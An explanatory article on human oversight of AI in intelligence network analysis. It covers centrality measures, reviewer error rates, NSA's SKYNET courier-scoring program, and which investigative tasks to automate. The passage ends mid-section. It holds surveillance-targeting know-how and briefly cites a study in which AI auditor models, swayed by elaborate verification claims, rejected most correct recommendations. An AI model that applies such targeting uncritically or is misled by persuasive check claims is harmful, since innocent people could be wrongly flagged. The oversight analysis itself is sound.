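# Human-in-the-loop design for AI-assisted social network analysis and intelligence work

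## How analysts study networks and where AI now does the work

Social network analysis is the study of who has dealings with whom. An analyst turns phone records, bank transfers or social media contacts into a map of people and the connections between them, then measures the map to find groups and the people who link them. Intelligence services, police forces and investigators at online platforms use it. Software now does much of the sorting and measuring, and has begun to do some of the writing. Human-in-the-loop design means deciding where in that process a person must review the software's output and what that person can do about it.

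Intelligence work is meant to help someone make a decision. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot observe first-hand, such as another government's deliberations, and they want less uncertainty in return. *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (Sparrow, 1991) quotes a Scotland Yard training manual that divides the process into collection, evaluation, collation, analysis and dissemination, and warns that without analysis the rest amounts to storing and retrieving unrelated data. A network map belongs to the analysis stage, but the person who asked for it usually wants something more specific, such as which of forty people to put under surveillance.

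### A network of seven people

Suppose detectives investigating car thefts have the phone records of seven people. They draw a line between any two who called each other at least five times in a month.

```
Ana                     Finn
 |  \                  /  |
 |   Carl -- Dina -- Eva  |
 |  /                  \  |
Ben                     Gus
```

Each person is a node and each line is a tie, so this network has seven nodes and eight ties. Nodes can also be accounts, companies or vehicles, and a tie can stand for any recorded relation, such as a payment, a shared address or a meeting.

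Ana, Ben and Carl all call one another, and so do Eva, Finn and Gus. Each trio is a community, a set of nodes with many ties inside it and few leading out. *Criminal Network Analysis and Visualization* (Xu and Chen, 2005) describes how to check how separate two groups are by dividing the number of ties between them by the number possible. Here, none of the 9 possible ties exists, so the result is 0. Dina fits neither trio, or fits both equally well, so a program that has to assign everyone to a community will put her in one of them arbitrarily.

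The simplest measure of a person's importance is degree, the number of ties they have. Carl and Eva have three each, and everybody else, including Dina, has two. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest chains between pairs of other people pass through a person. Dina has the highest betweenness, 9, because three people sit on each side of her and all nine chains from one side to the other run through her. Carl scores 8, because Ana and Ben both need him to reach Dina, Eva, Finn and Gus. Eva also scores 8, and the other four score 0. If two chains between a pair are equally short, each counts as a half. Programs often divide the total by the number of pairs of other people, which here turns Dina's 9 into 9/15, or 0.6. A third measure, closeness, reflects how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else, and Dina ranks first on that too.

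*Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* explains that in a star, where one person has a tie to everybody and the others have none among themselves, that person leads on all three measures. In most networks, different people can lead on different measures, so an analyst has to know what each measure can support. Xu and Chen write that a high degree may imply leadership and a high betweenness may mark a gatekeeper, but the scores alone don't prove either role. Dina could be the broker who passes stolen cars from the thieves to the exporters, or she could run the café where both groups order lunch, and the phone records would look the same. Missing data can also change her score. If Ana and Finn talk regularly on phones the detectives don't know about, the true network has one more tie, Dina's betweenness falls from 9 to 2, and Ana and Finn take the lead with 4 each.

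### From wall charts to language models

For years police analysts drew these maps by hand. The standard form was the Anacapa chart, named after the Californian firm that developed it in the 1970s. In Sparrow's description, the analyst tabulated who had links to whom, placed the person with the most links in the middle, and worked outwards, drawing solid lines for confirmed relationships and dotted lines for unconfirmed ones. Sparrow objected that the person in the middle might simply be the one the police knew most about. The most famous map of this kind is by Valdis Krebs, a business consultant who read the newspapers daily in the autumn of 2001 and added the September 11 hijackers and their associates to a chart as reports appeared. *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) covered 37 people. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, ranked first on degree and closeness, but Nawaf Alhazmi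 scored higher on betweenness (0.334 to Atta's 0.318). *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, also by Krebs, enlarged the map to roughly 60 people and ranked Atta first on all three measures and Alhazmi fourth on betweenness. Krebs warned in both that one newly discovered conspirator or tie can change who ranks first. He also thought the method served prosecution better than prevention, since investigators found the connections quickly once they knew whom to look at, and he cautioned that a link to a terrorist "does not prove guilt".

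Computers drew network charts before they analyzed them. In 1991 Sparrow could still call the computer a "versatile drawing board" on which the analyst picked every link. One exception was an FBI prototype called Big Floyd, which compared a suspect's links with templates of particular crimes, built from experienced investigators' knowledge, and could infer that Smith was probably guilty of embezzlement. Later programs such as Analyst's Notebook drew charts automatically from a spreadsheet, and the next generation also identified communities and central people. Xu and Chen tested one of these newer systems on 30 students. The students took about 6 seconds to identify a central member of a group with the system and 27 seconds with a chart alone, but they did not get significantly more answers right. Xu and Chen plausibly attribute this to the small, simple test networks, but the test still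 showed a gain only in speed. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can now extract names and relationships from written reports and draft the finished assessment.

### The steps of the work

Whatever the tools, an investigation goes through eight steps. Analysts often go back a step or two when new information arrives.

1. Setting the question. Somebody decides what the network is for and whom to include. Sparrow's examples include who is central in an organisation, and which three people's removal would cut a drug supply line.
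2. Collecting. The team gathers the raw records, such as phone logs, bank transactions, vehicle registrations and surveillance reports.
3. Entity resolution. An analyst or a program decides whether two records refer to the same person. Xu and Chen note that police databases may hold several inconsistent entries for one offender, who then looks like several people.
4. Extracting ties. Somebody has to rule on what counts as a connection and how strong it is. Krebs gave the strongest ties to hijackers who had lived or studied together and the weakest to those with a single recorded transaction or an occasional meeting.
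5. Computing measures. Software calculates degree, betweenness and the rest, and sorts the nodes into communities.
6. Interpreting roles. Here the analyst works out whether Dina is a broker or a café owner, usually with evidence from outside the network.
7. Writing the assessment. The analyst sets out what the evidence supports and how confident the reader should be.
8. Acting. An official opens an investigation, asks for a warrant, closes an account, makes an arrest, or does nothing.

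Software computes the network measures, and nobody proposes returning that arithmetic to people. Automated entity resolution is also old. Xu and Chen mention a US Treasury system, in operation in the 1990s, that used rules of thumb to group financial transactions under individual names. Language models make a larger difference in extracting ties and in writing, which used to require a person to read the material. Errors can carry into later steps, so wrongly merging two people in step 3 can create a false broker in step 5.

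### What the agencies said in 2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of an agency's AI plans in a speech on 9 April. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency intends to put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. These would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to have them in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate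 AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among the areas they covered.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor says the report was written without human involvement, and The Decoder, relying on Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted", which could mean that an analyst reviewed every line. Defense One, Semafor and SCSP do not give the report's subject or say how the agency checked it. At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop so that analysts could experiment without unrefined output reaching policymakers.

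The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, puts more weight on speed. In the prepared text of his 30 June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (CIA, 2026), he promises "smart risks", experiments and corrections along the way, and says the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. He adds that "only people can decide which path to follow".

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, says its problem is the volume of data. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that he expects analysts to use AI to evaluate scattered information much faster than they can with present methods, which can take days or weeks. This kind of triage also determines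 which material an analyst reads.

*NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) quotes Kosiba as saying that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise reports that NSA staff give final approval and that the agency wants AI to help analysts, not replace them. Both articles give compliance with laws and regulations as the purpose of the check, but an assessment can comply and still name the wrong person.

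Much remains secret. Kosiba did not identify the models the NSA relies on, and none of these statements gives an error rate for any tool or describes what a reviewer sees. The American Civil Liberties Union alleged in a lawsuit, ACLU (2024), that the NSA had completed studies, roadmaps and implementation plans for AI that the public had never seen. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on the United Kingdom, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It reasonably infers from them that agencies can "likely" use AI to map relationships and identify targets. Because of this secrecy, most of the evidence on how well human review works has to come from experiments and from surveillance systems whose records have become public.

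### Words for review and error

When officials promise that a human will check an AI system's output, they may mean either of two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the output before it takes effect. For example, a platform's software may flag an account for suspension, but the account stays open until an investigator agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In that case, the software suspends the account itself, and the account stays suspended unless an investigator notices a mistake and restores it.

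A designer has to count mistakes to judge either arrangement. Suppose the platform searches 100,000 accounts for members of a fraud ring, and 100 of the accounts belong to the ring. A tool flags 1,000 accounts, including 80 of those 100.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of real cases in the whole population under search | 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to the ring, a base rate of 0.1%. |
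| False positive | An innocent or irrelevant case that the tool flags or the reviewer confirms | The tool flags 920 accounts that have nothing to do with the ring. |
| Miss | A real case that the tool does not flag or the reviewer does not confirm | The tool passes over 20 of the ring's accounts. |
| Precision | The share of flagged or confirmed cases that are real | 80 of the 1,000 flags are right, a precision of 8%. |

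The last three need counting twice, once for the tool's flags and once after a reviewer has confirmed, corrected or rejected them. Clearing an innocent account removes a false positive, but clearing a real member of the ring adds a miss. A reviewer who sees only the flags cannot find the 20 accounts the tool missed.

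## Calculating what a human reviewer can change

Suppose an intelligence service searches 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to the people it is looking for. Its tool has a hit rate of 90%, so it flags 90 of those 100 accounts, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The tool's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the people the service is looking for, is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%.

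### One reviewer

Now add an analyst, Rosa, who reads all 1,090 flags. She confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

```
Targets confirmed:        100 × 0.90  × 0.90 =  81
Others confirmed:     999,900 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 100
Targets missed:           100 − 81           =  19
Precision:                 81 / (81 + 100)   = 45%
```

Rosa removes 900 false positives, which makes an account on her list more than five times as likely to be a target as one on the tool's list. She also clears nine real targets, which raises the misses from 10 to 19. Although she judges nine flags in ten correctly, most of the accounts she confirms are still innocent, because she started with eleven false flags for every real one.

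The outcome depends heavily on how many false flags the reviewer accepts. If she accepted half of them, she would confirm 81 targets and 500 innocent accounts. Precision would be 14%, even though the service could truthfully say that a human had checked every name.

Rosa sees only what the tool flags, so even perfect judgement wouldn't let her correct its 10 misses. Doctors face the same limit when they give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, states that the combined hit rate is the product of the two tests' hit rates. A second test therefore can't raise the hit rate above that of the first, however good it is at clearing healthy people.

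Reviewers can find the cases an AI missed only by looking at cases it did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing its flags alone, and 25 did when they added ordinary review of unflagged cases. This works where errors are common. In the million accounts, the ten missed targets are spread among 998,910 unflagged ones, so Rosa would have to read about 100,000 accounts at random to find one. She might do better by following the ties of the targets she has confirmed, but that new search would produce its own false positives.

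### A second reviewer

The service could ask a second analyst, Sam, to read the flags Rosa confirmed, and act only if both agree. If Sam has the same error rates as Rosa and his errors are independent of hers, he is as likely to err on a case she got wrong as on one she got right. He confirms 90% of her 81 targets and 10% of her 100 false positives, which leaves about 73 targets and 10 false positives. Precision is now 88%, and the misses have risen to 27.

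If Sam instead makes exactly the same mistakes as Rosa, he agrees with her every time. The list stays at 81 targets and 100 false positives, so the service pays a second salary without improving the list.

Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between these two extremes. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how far their tests' errors overlap. Veterinary researchers, who often have to combine imperfect tests, have a way to measure this overlap. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* uses a scale on which 0 means that two tests agree on wrong answers only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they make all the same errors. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*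 accounts for the overlap by adding a covariance to the product of the two hit rates. For Rosa and Sam, the covariance can range from 0 to 0.09. At the halfway point, their combined hit rate is 0.81 + 0.045, or 85.5%, and their combined false-alarm rate is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

| Who must confirm | Targets confirmed | False positives | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (tool alone) | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
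| Rosa | 81 | 100 | 19 | 45% |
| Rosa, accepting half of the false flags | 81 | 500 | 19 | 14% |
| Rosa and Sam, independent errors | 73 | 10 | 27 | 88% |
| Rosa and Sam, errors half overlapping | 77 | 55 | 23 | 58% |
| Rosa and Sam, identical errors | 81 | 100 | 19 | 45% |
| Either Rosa or Sam, independent errors | 89 | 190 | 11 | 32% |

In the last row, both analysts read all the flags and one confirmation is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this rule "believe the positive", and calls the rule that requires both analysts to confirm "believe the negative". Believing the positive brings the hit rate nearly back to its level before Rosa's review, but produces 90 more false positives. It still cannot reduce the number of misses below the tool's own 10.

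Two reviewers' mistakes can overlap more for one kind of error than for the other. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) report on 169 examiners who compared prints without seeing one another's answers. No two examiners made the same false positive, though false positives were so rare that there was little chance for any to coincide. Misses were common, and examiners frequently made them on the same pairs of prints. If Rosa and Sam resemble these examiners, Sam is well placed to catch the innocent accounts that Rosa confirms as targets. He would be less useful for rechecking the flags she rejected, because he would often miss the same targets.

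Sam's independence also depends on whether he knows Rosa's decision. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reviews the tests that firearms examiners take and argues that a second examiner who knows the first one's verdict tends to reinforce errors instead of catching them. It recommends that laboratories hide the verdict, but notes that nobody has yet established how well blind checking works. To hide Rosa's decision, the service would have to give Sam the account and the evidence without her decision or notes, and mix in some flags she rejected so that he can't infer her decision.

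The tool and Rosa can also make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. An innocent account that the tool flags may look suspicious to Rosa for the same reason. So the 10% in the calculation has to be her error rate on accounts the tool has flagged. Her error rate on accounts picked at random would probably be lower, and using it would make the arrangement look better than it is.

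### A better reviewer and a stricter one

Rosa could cut her false positives by learning to tell targets from innocent accounts more accurately, or by demanding more evidence before she confirms anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, has a separate measure for each.

Suppose each flag leaves Rosa with some degree of suspicion. Real targets usually make her more suspicious than innocent accounts do, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. (In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate instead.) Rosa confirms every flag that makes her more suspicious than a certain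 level, and the criterion, c, is how far that level lies above the midpoint between the curves. It is positive if she is strict and negative if she is lenient.

```
d′ =   z(H) − z(F)
c  = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

H is Rosa's hit rate, F is her false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For Rosa, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0.

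| Rosa | H | F | d′ | c | Targets confirmed | False positives | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| Stricter | 59% | 1% | 2.56 | 1.04 | 53 | 10 | 47 |
| Better | 96% | 4% | 3.50 | 0 | 86 | 40 | 14 |
| Accepting half of the false flags | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 81 | 500 | 19 |

If Rosa becomes stricter, she leaves only 10 false positives but loses 28 more targets. She would leave fewer false positives and also lose fewer targets if she became better at telling targets from non-targets. Adding Sam's independent opinion is also an improvement, because the two together leave the same 10 false positives as a stricter Rosa but keep 73 targets instead of 53. Treated as a single reviewer, the pair has a d′ of 3.2.

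An inspector who counts only the false positives that Rosa removes will therefore reward strictness. Counting only the errors a reviewer catches has the same weakness. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had AI models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and attached increasingly elaborate accounts of how the recommendation had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. Meanwhile the most susceptible of them went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. (These researchers treat a rejection as the signal, so in their paper a stricter auditor has a more negative c.)

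A reviewer's d′ also depends on the material. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, applied these formulas to people checking the false matches of face recognition software. Their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24 on the matches that got past the software's stricter settings, because those faces were more alike. A service that improves its tool should expect fewer false flags, but it should measure Rosa again because the remaining ones may be harder. If she gets every test case right, z is infinite and the formula fails. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the hits and one to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21 (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

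How strict Rosa ought to be depends on how rare real flags are and on what each mistake costs. Under the standard rule, she should confirm a flag only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from an innocent account:

```
β = (false flags / real flags) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)
c = ln(β) / d′
```

The best c depends on the mix among the flags, about 1,000 false to 90 real, not the mix among the million accounts. If missing a target is as bad as confirming an innocent account, β is about 11 and the best c is 0.94. Rosa would then confirm about 57 targets and 13 innocent accounts. By keeping c at 0, she acts as though missing a target were 11 times as bad. That may be sensible if confirmation leads only to a closer look, but it is much harder to defend if it leads to an arrest. Most reviewers are never given a ratio for weighing the two mistakes,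 so they choose one without knowing it.

The same formulas apply to the tool, whose d′ is 4.37. Lowering its threshold until it flags 95 targets instead of 90 would raise the false flags from 1,000 to about 3,200. Rosa would have to read three times as many flags, and she would confirm four or five more targets and wrongly confirm 220 more innocent accounts.

### SKYNET

The NSA ran a search of this kind on phone records from Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides from June 2012 leaked by Edward Snowden, describes how the agency tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders from their travel and phone use. Analysts scored about 55 million "selectors", which are phone identifiers, and one person may use several. With the threshold set so that the program missed half of the known couriers, its false-alarm rate was 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts expanded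 the training data with phone numbers from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers.

A false-positive rate of 0.18% across 55 million selectors gives 99,000 false flags, the figure in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and elsewhere. The lower rate gives 4,400. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, got 15,000 because they applied the lower rate to the whole population of Pakistan, most of whom the NSA had not scored. The program would also flag half of the real couriers, but the slides don't estimate how many there were. If 1,000 of the selectors belonged to couriers, the improved program would flag 500 of them along with the 4,400 others, for a precision of about 10%. If only 100 did, precision would be about 1%.

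Both published rates rest on very little data. The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held each one back in turn, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one from 100,000 randomly chosen selectors. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% therefore means eight selectors. The miss rate is even less certain. If the program missed four of the seven phones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The more serious objection from Patrick Ball, a statistician whom Grothoff and Porup interviewed, is that seven people from one known group are a poor guide to couriers outside it. He also said the results would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records, but that objection seems to fail because the slides describe holding records back.

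Ball was also right about the trade-off between misses and false flags. Assuming bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough guide here, the improved program has a d′ of about 3.8. Cutting its misses from 50% to 10% would raise the number of false flags from 4,400 to roughly 350,000.

To check the full search, the analysts counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring selectors the NSA was already monitoring. They found 21, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The result was evidently not a coincidence, but a monitored selector need not belong to a courier, and the other 479 remained unexplained. The slides identify Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest scorer among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. His job included interviewing al-Qaeda's leaders, so he may well have travelled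 like a courier. The Intercept (2015) noted that his slide also included a terrorist watch list number, which suggests that the government already had a file on him. An analyst who looked him up to check the flag would have found a file that seemed to confirm it, without learning whether the file was right.

Little is known about what people did with the flags. A companion deck that The Intercept published the same day includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports, but it gives no figures for how many reports the analysts rejected or how often the analysts were right. The courier slides call their results preliminary and don't show which threshold the NSA later used, whether it put the program into regular service, or whether a score ever contributed to a drone strike. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. A reviewer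 like Rosa would have cut 4,400 false flags to 440, and one who accepted half of them would have left 2,200.

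## Deciding which tasks stay with people

The NSA's courier program gathered phone records, scored them and ranked the phones. Deciding what to do about a highly ranked phone is separate work, and a service can automate the ranking without automating the decision. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the work that people share with machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer chooses a level of automation for each stage. For decisions, the levels run from 1 to 10:

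1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
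10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A system with a human in the loop stays at level 5 or below. Levels 6 and 7 put the human on the loop, and from level 8 upwards the human may not find out in time to intervene. A platform looking for a fraud ring could let software collect login records and work out which accounts share a device without asking anyone, but require an investigator's approval before it suspends an account. The software would then operate close to level 10 for the first two stages and at level 5 for the others.

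The model lists a designer's choices better than it predicts their results. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with one of its critics that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Aviation has a simpler rule. Under the design standard in *Automation*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, designers should automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement. This makes sense for a pilot who may have to take over within seconds. A service with a million accounts to search wants people to be less involved in most of them, so it has to decide task by task where their involvement matters.

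### Six tests for a task

The first consideration is whether a person can check the output faster than they can redo the work. Suppose T is the time the task takes by hand, C is the time it takes to check the software's version, and p is the share of outputs that fail the check and need redoing.

```
Using the software saves time if   C + pT < T
```

Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to read a surveillance report and list who met whom. If software produces the list and links each tie to the sentence it came from, the analyst can check it in 5 minutes. If one list in five has to be redone, the average time is 5 + 6 = 11 minutes, a saving of 19 minutes per report. Now suppose an assessment takes 8 hours to write by hand, and a software draft takes 6 hours to check because the checker has to go back to the sources. If three drafts in ten need rewriting, the average is 6 + 2.4 = 8.4 hours,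 slightly more than writing the assessment by hand.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* explains that finished assessments take so long to check because they leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources. It proposes that AI tools record each step as the analyst works. If such a log cut checking to 3 hours, the average would fall to 5.4 hours, provided the log showed what the conclusion was actually based on. The formula also assumes that the check finds the errors. An analyst who reads only the linked sentences will catch a meeting the software invented but miss one it left out.

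Next, a service should find out whether people or software now do the task better by giving both the same cases with known answers. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, cites Paul Meehl's 1954 finding that experts made more wrong predictions than statistical systems. It also points out that such comparisons need a correct answer to score against. Adding a person does not necessarily improve a good system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the software is clearly better, spot checks may therefore be wiser than having a person approve every case.

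Whether feedback arrives depends partly on the kind of question. Dstl distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that new information can supply and somebody can check, such as whether two phones belong to the same man. A mystery depends on human behaviour and may have no answer yet, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Software and people can both learn from their mistakes on puzzles, but often can't on mysteries. Acting on a judgement can also prevent feedback, because once a platform has suspended an account, nobody will see what its owner would have done next.

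How reversible an error is depends partly on how soon somebody notices it. A program that wrongly merges two people's records can separate them again in seconds if it kept the originals. If the mistake stands for six months, an analyst also has to find every conclusion that relied on the merged record. Some errors can't be undone even if they are noticed quickly, such as a wrongful arrest.

An opponent may also be shaping the data. Suppose Dina, who had the highest betweenness in the network of seven, really is the broker and buys a second phone, so that she can call Carl on one and Eva on the other. Software that treats each phone as a person will draw two separate networks, in which both of Dina's phones score 0 and Carl and Eva lead with 2 each. The software calculates these scores correctly, but they no longer show that Dina is the broker. A tool's error rate on old cases is a poor guide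 to how it will perform once its targets know what it measures.

The last test is whether a named person must be able to explain the individual decision to a court, an inspector or the person affected, and face consequences if it was unjustified. A detective who arrests Dina has to give a reason for arresting her in particular. Nobody has to give a separate reason for each of the 998,910 accounts that the tool in the earlier example did not flag, although somebody should answer for the threshold.

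### Three verdicts

These tests lead to one of three verdicts. "Automate" means that software does the task and people examine samples. "Assist" means that software proposes and a person approves or corrects, at levels 2 to 5. "Keep manual" means that a person forms the judgement without a recommendation from the software, which may still fetch and display evidence. A designer can reach the verdict in this order:

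1. If someone must answer for the individual decision, keep it manual.
2. Otherwise, automate it if the software is at least as good as people, feedback arrives and errors are reversible. If an opponent can shape the data, do this only where people also examine a random sample that the software did not choose.
3. For everything else, use the software to assist if its output is cheaper to check than to redo. If not, keep the task manual.

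The table applies this to the eight steps of an investigation and splits any step that contains different kinds of work. The entries are judgements about a typical investigation, and a service should replace them with its own measurements.

| Task | Cheaper to check than redo? | Who is better now? | Does feedback arrive? | Reversible? | Can an opponent shape it? | Must someone answer for each case? | Verdict |
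|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and the network's boundary | No | Untested | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Keep manual |
| Choosing whose records to collect | No | Untested | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Keep manual |
| Transcribing and translating in common languages | Yes | Software | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Automate |
| Merging records with the same passport number | Yes | Software | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Automate |
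| Merging records with similar names | Yes | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | Assist |
| Extracting ties from reports | Yes, except omissions | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | Assist |
| Computing measures and communities | Yes | Software | Yes | Yes | Only the input | No | Automate |
| Ranking accounts for review | Yes, by sampling | Software | From samples | Yes | Yes | No | Automate, with random samples |
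| Finding evidence about a person's role | Yes | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | Assist |
| Attributing a role or intent | No | Untested | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Keep manual |
| Drafting and editing text | Yes, if claims link to sources | Varies | Yes | Until release | Indirectly | No | Assist |
| Stating confidence | No | Untested | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Keep manual |
| Suspending an account | Yes | Varies | Through appeals | Mostly | Yes | For the policy | Assist |
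| Arresting or searching someone, or using force | No | Untested | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | Keep manual |

Every manual row includes the entry "Untested." Nobody has shown that people are more accurate at these tasks, so the case for keeping them manual depends mainly on the other tests.

### Boundary, role, confidence and action

Setting the network's boundary should stay with people because it can change who appears most central. If software included everyone within two steps of a suspect, starting from Ana, it would reach Ben, Carl and Dina, and Dina's betweenness would be 0. Three steps add Eva, which gives Dina 3 and Carl 4. Only at four steps, with all seven people included, does Dina rank first, with 9. Krebs's maps of the September 11 hijackers changed in the same way when he enlarged them.

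Software can instantly run all three versions and should show how the ranking changes, but it cannot choose between them because the right boundary depends on what the detectives want to know. Ana's trio may be enough to find out who steals the cars, but to find out who sells them abroad, the detectives need both sides. The boundary also determines whose private lives they examine. If everyone has 50 contacts, two steps reach up to 2,500 people and three steps reach up to 125,000, and someone has to justify looking at the additional people.

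Attributing a role or an intention is harder. Whether Dina owns a café is a puzzle that a program searching business registers may solve faster than a detective, but whether she knows what her customers do for a living is closer to a mystery. In Ahmad Zaidan's case, more travel records would not have shown whether he was a courier or a journalist.

Dstl argues that analysts bring something to attributing intent that current AI lacks. It relies on research into how firefighters and surgeons decide under pressure, by recognising a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagining how an action would turn out. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because firefighters' intuition becomes reliable through finding out within minutes whether they were right, and an analyst who decides that a stranger is a conspirator may never find out. Experience with a particular group or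 region surely helps, but a service should not assume that its analysts' intuition is accurate because they are confident in it. The better reasons for keeping the task manual are that opponents try to disguise their roles and that a label such as "courier" can stay attached to someone for years. Software can help by listing facts that would distinguish between the explanations, such as whether both groups call Dina only around lunchtime.

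A program can check whether a draft states a confidence level, as agencies' writing standards require. For puzzles, software can often also work out what that level should be. If a team checks 100 record matches that the tool scored at 0.9 and finds 70 correct, it can treat a score of 0.9 as a 70% chance that the match is right. But no comparable set of cases exists for the claim that Dina is the broker. Her position also depends on ties that nobody has recorded, such as a possible one between Ana and Finn. The likelihood of such a gap depends on how the detectives collected the records and which phones they may have missed, so a program given only the finished network cannot estimate it.

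Dstl illustrates the difficulty with a sailor who follows clues to a secret beach and lands somewhere that may be the right place, but nobody is there to confirm it. The sailor's boss later says it was wrong and recommends more sleep and better glasses. The advice may be sensible, but the sailor still doesn't know where the beach is. Similarly, correcting an analyst's biases will not show how far a judgement is from the truth unless somebody eventually learns the truth.

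Acting against a person requires a judgement about how serious a false positive is relative to a miss, which data can't supply. A program can apply a ratio of 1, 10 or 100 equally well, but a person has to choose it. For an arrest, a person also has to decide whether the evidence in that case is strong enough. A reversible step such as a temporary suspension can reasonably operate at level 5, but the platform should still be able to say who approved it and on what evidence.

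### Whether the manual tasks should stay manual

Some people who work on intelligence and AI think lists like this one are too cautious. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, criticises managers who ban generative AI or confine it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. It predicts that future systems will transform analysis, so rules based on what AI can do now will soon hold analysts back. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes moving in three phases to teams of people and machines that collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence.

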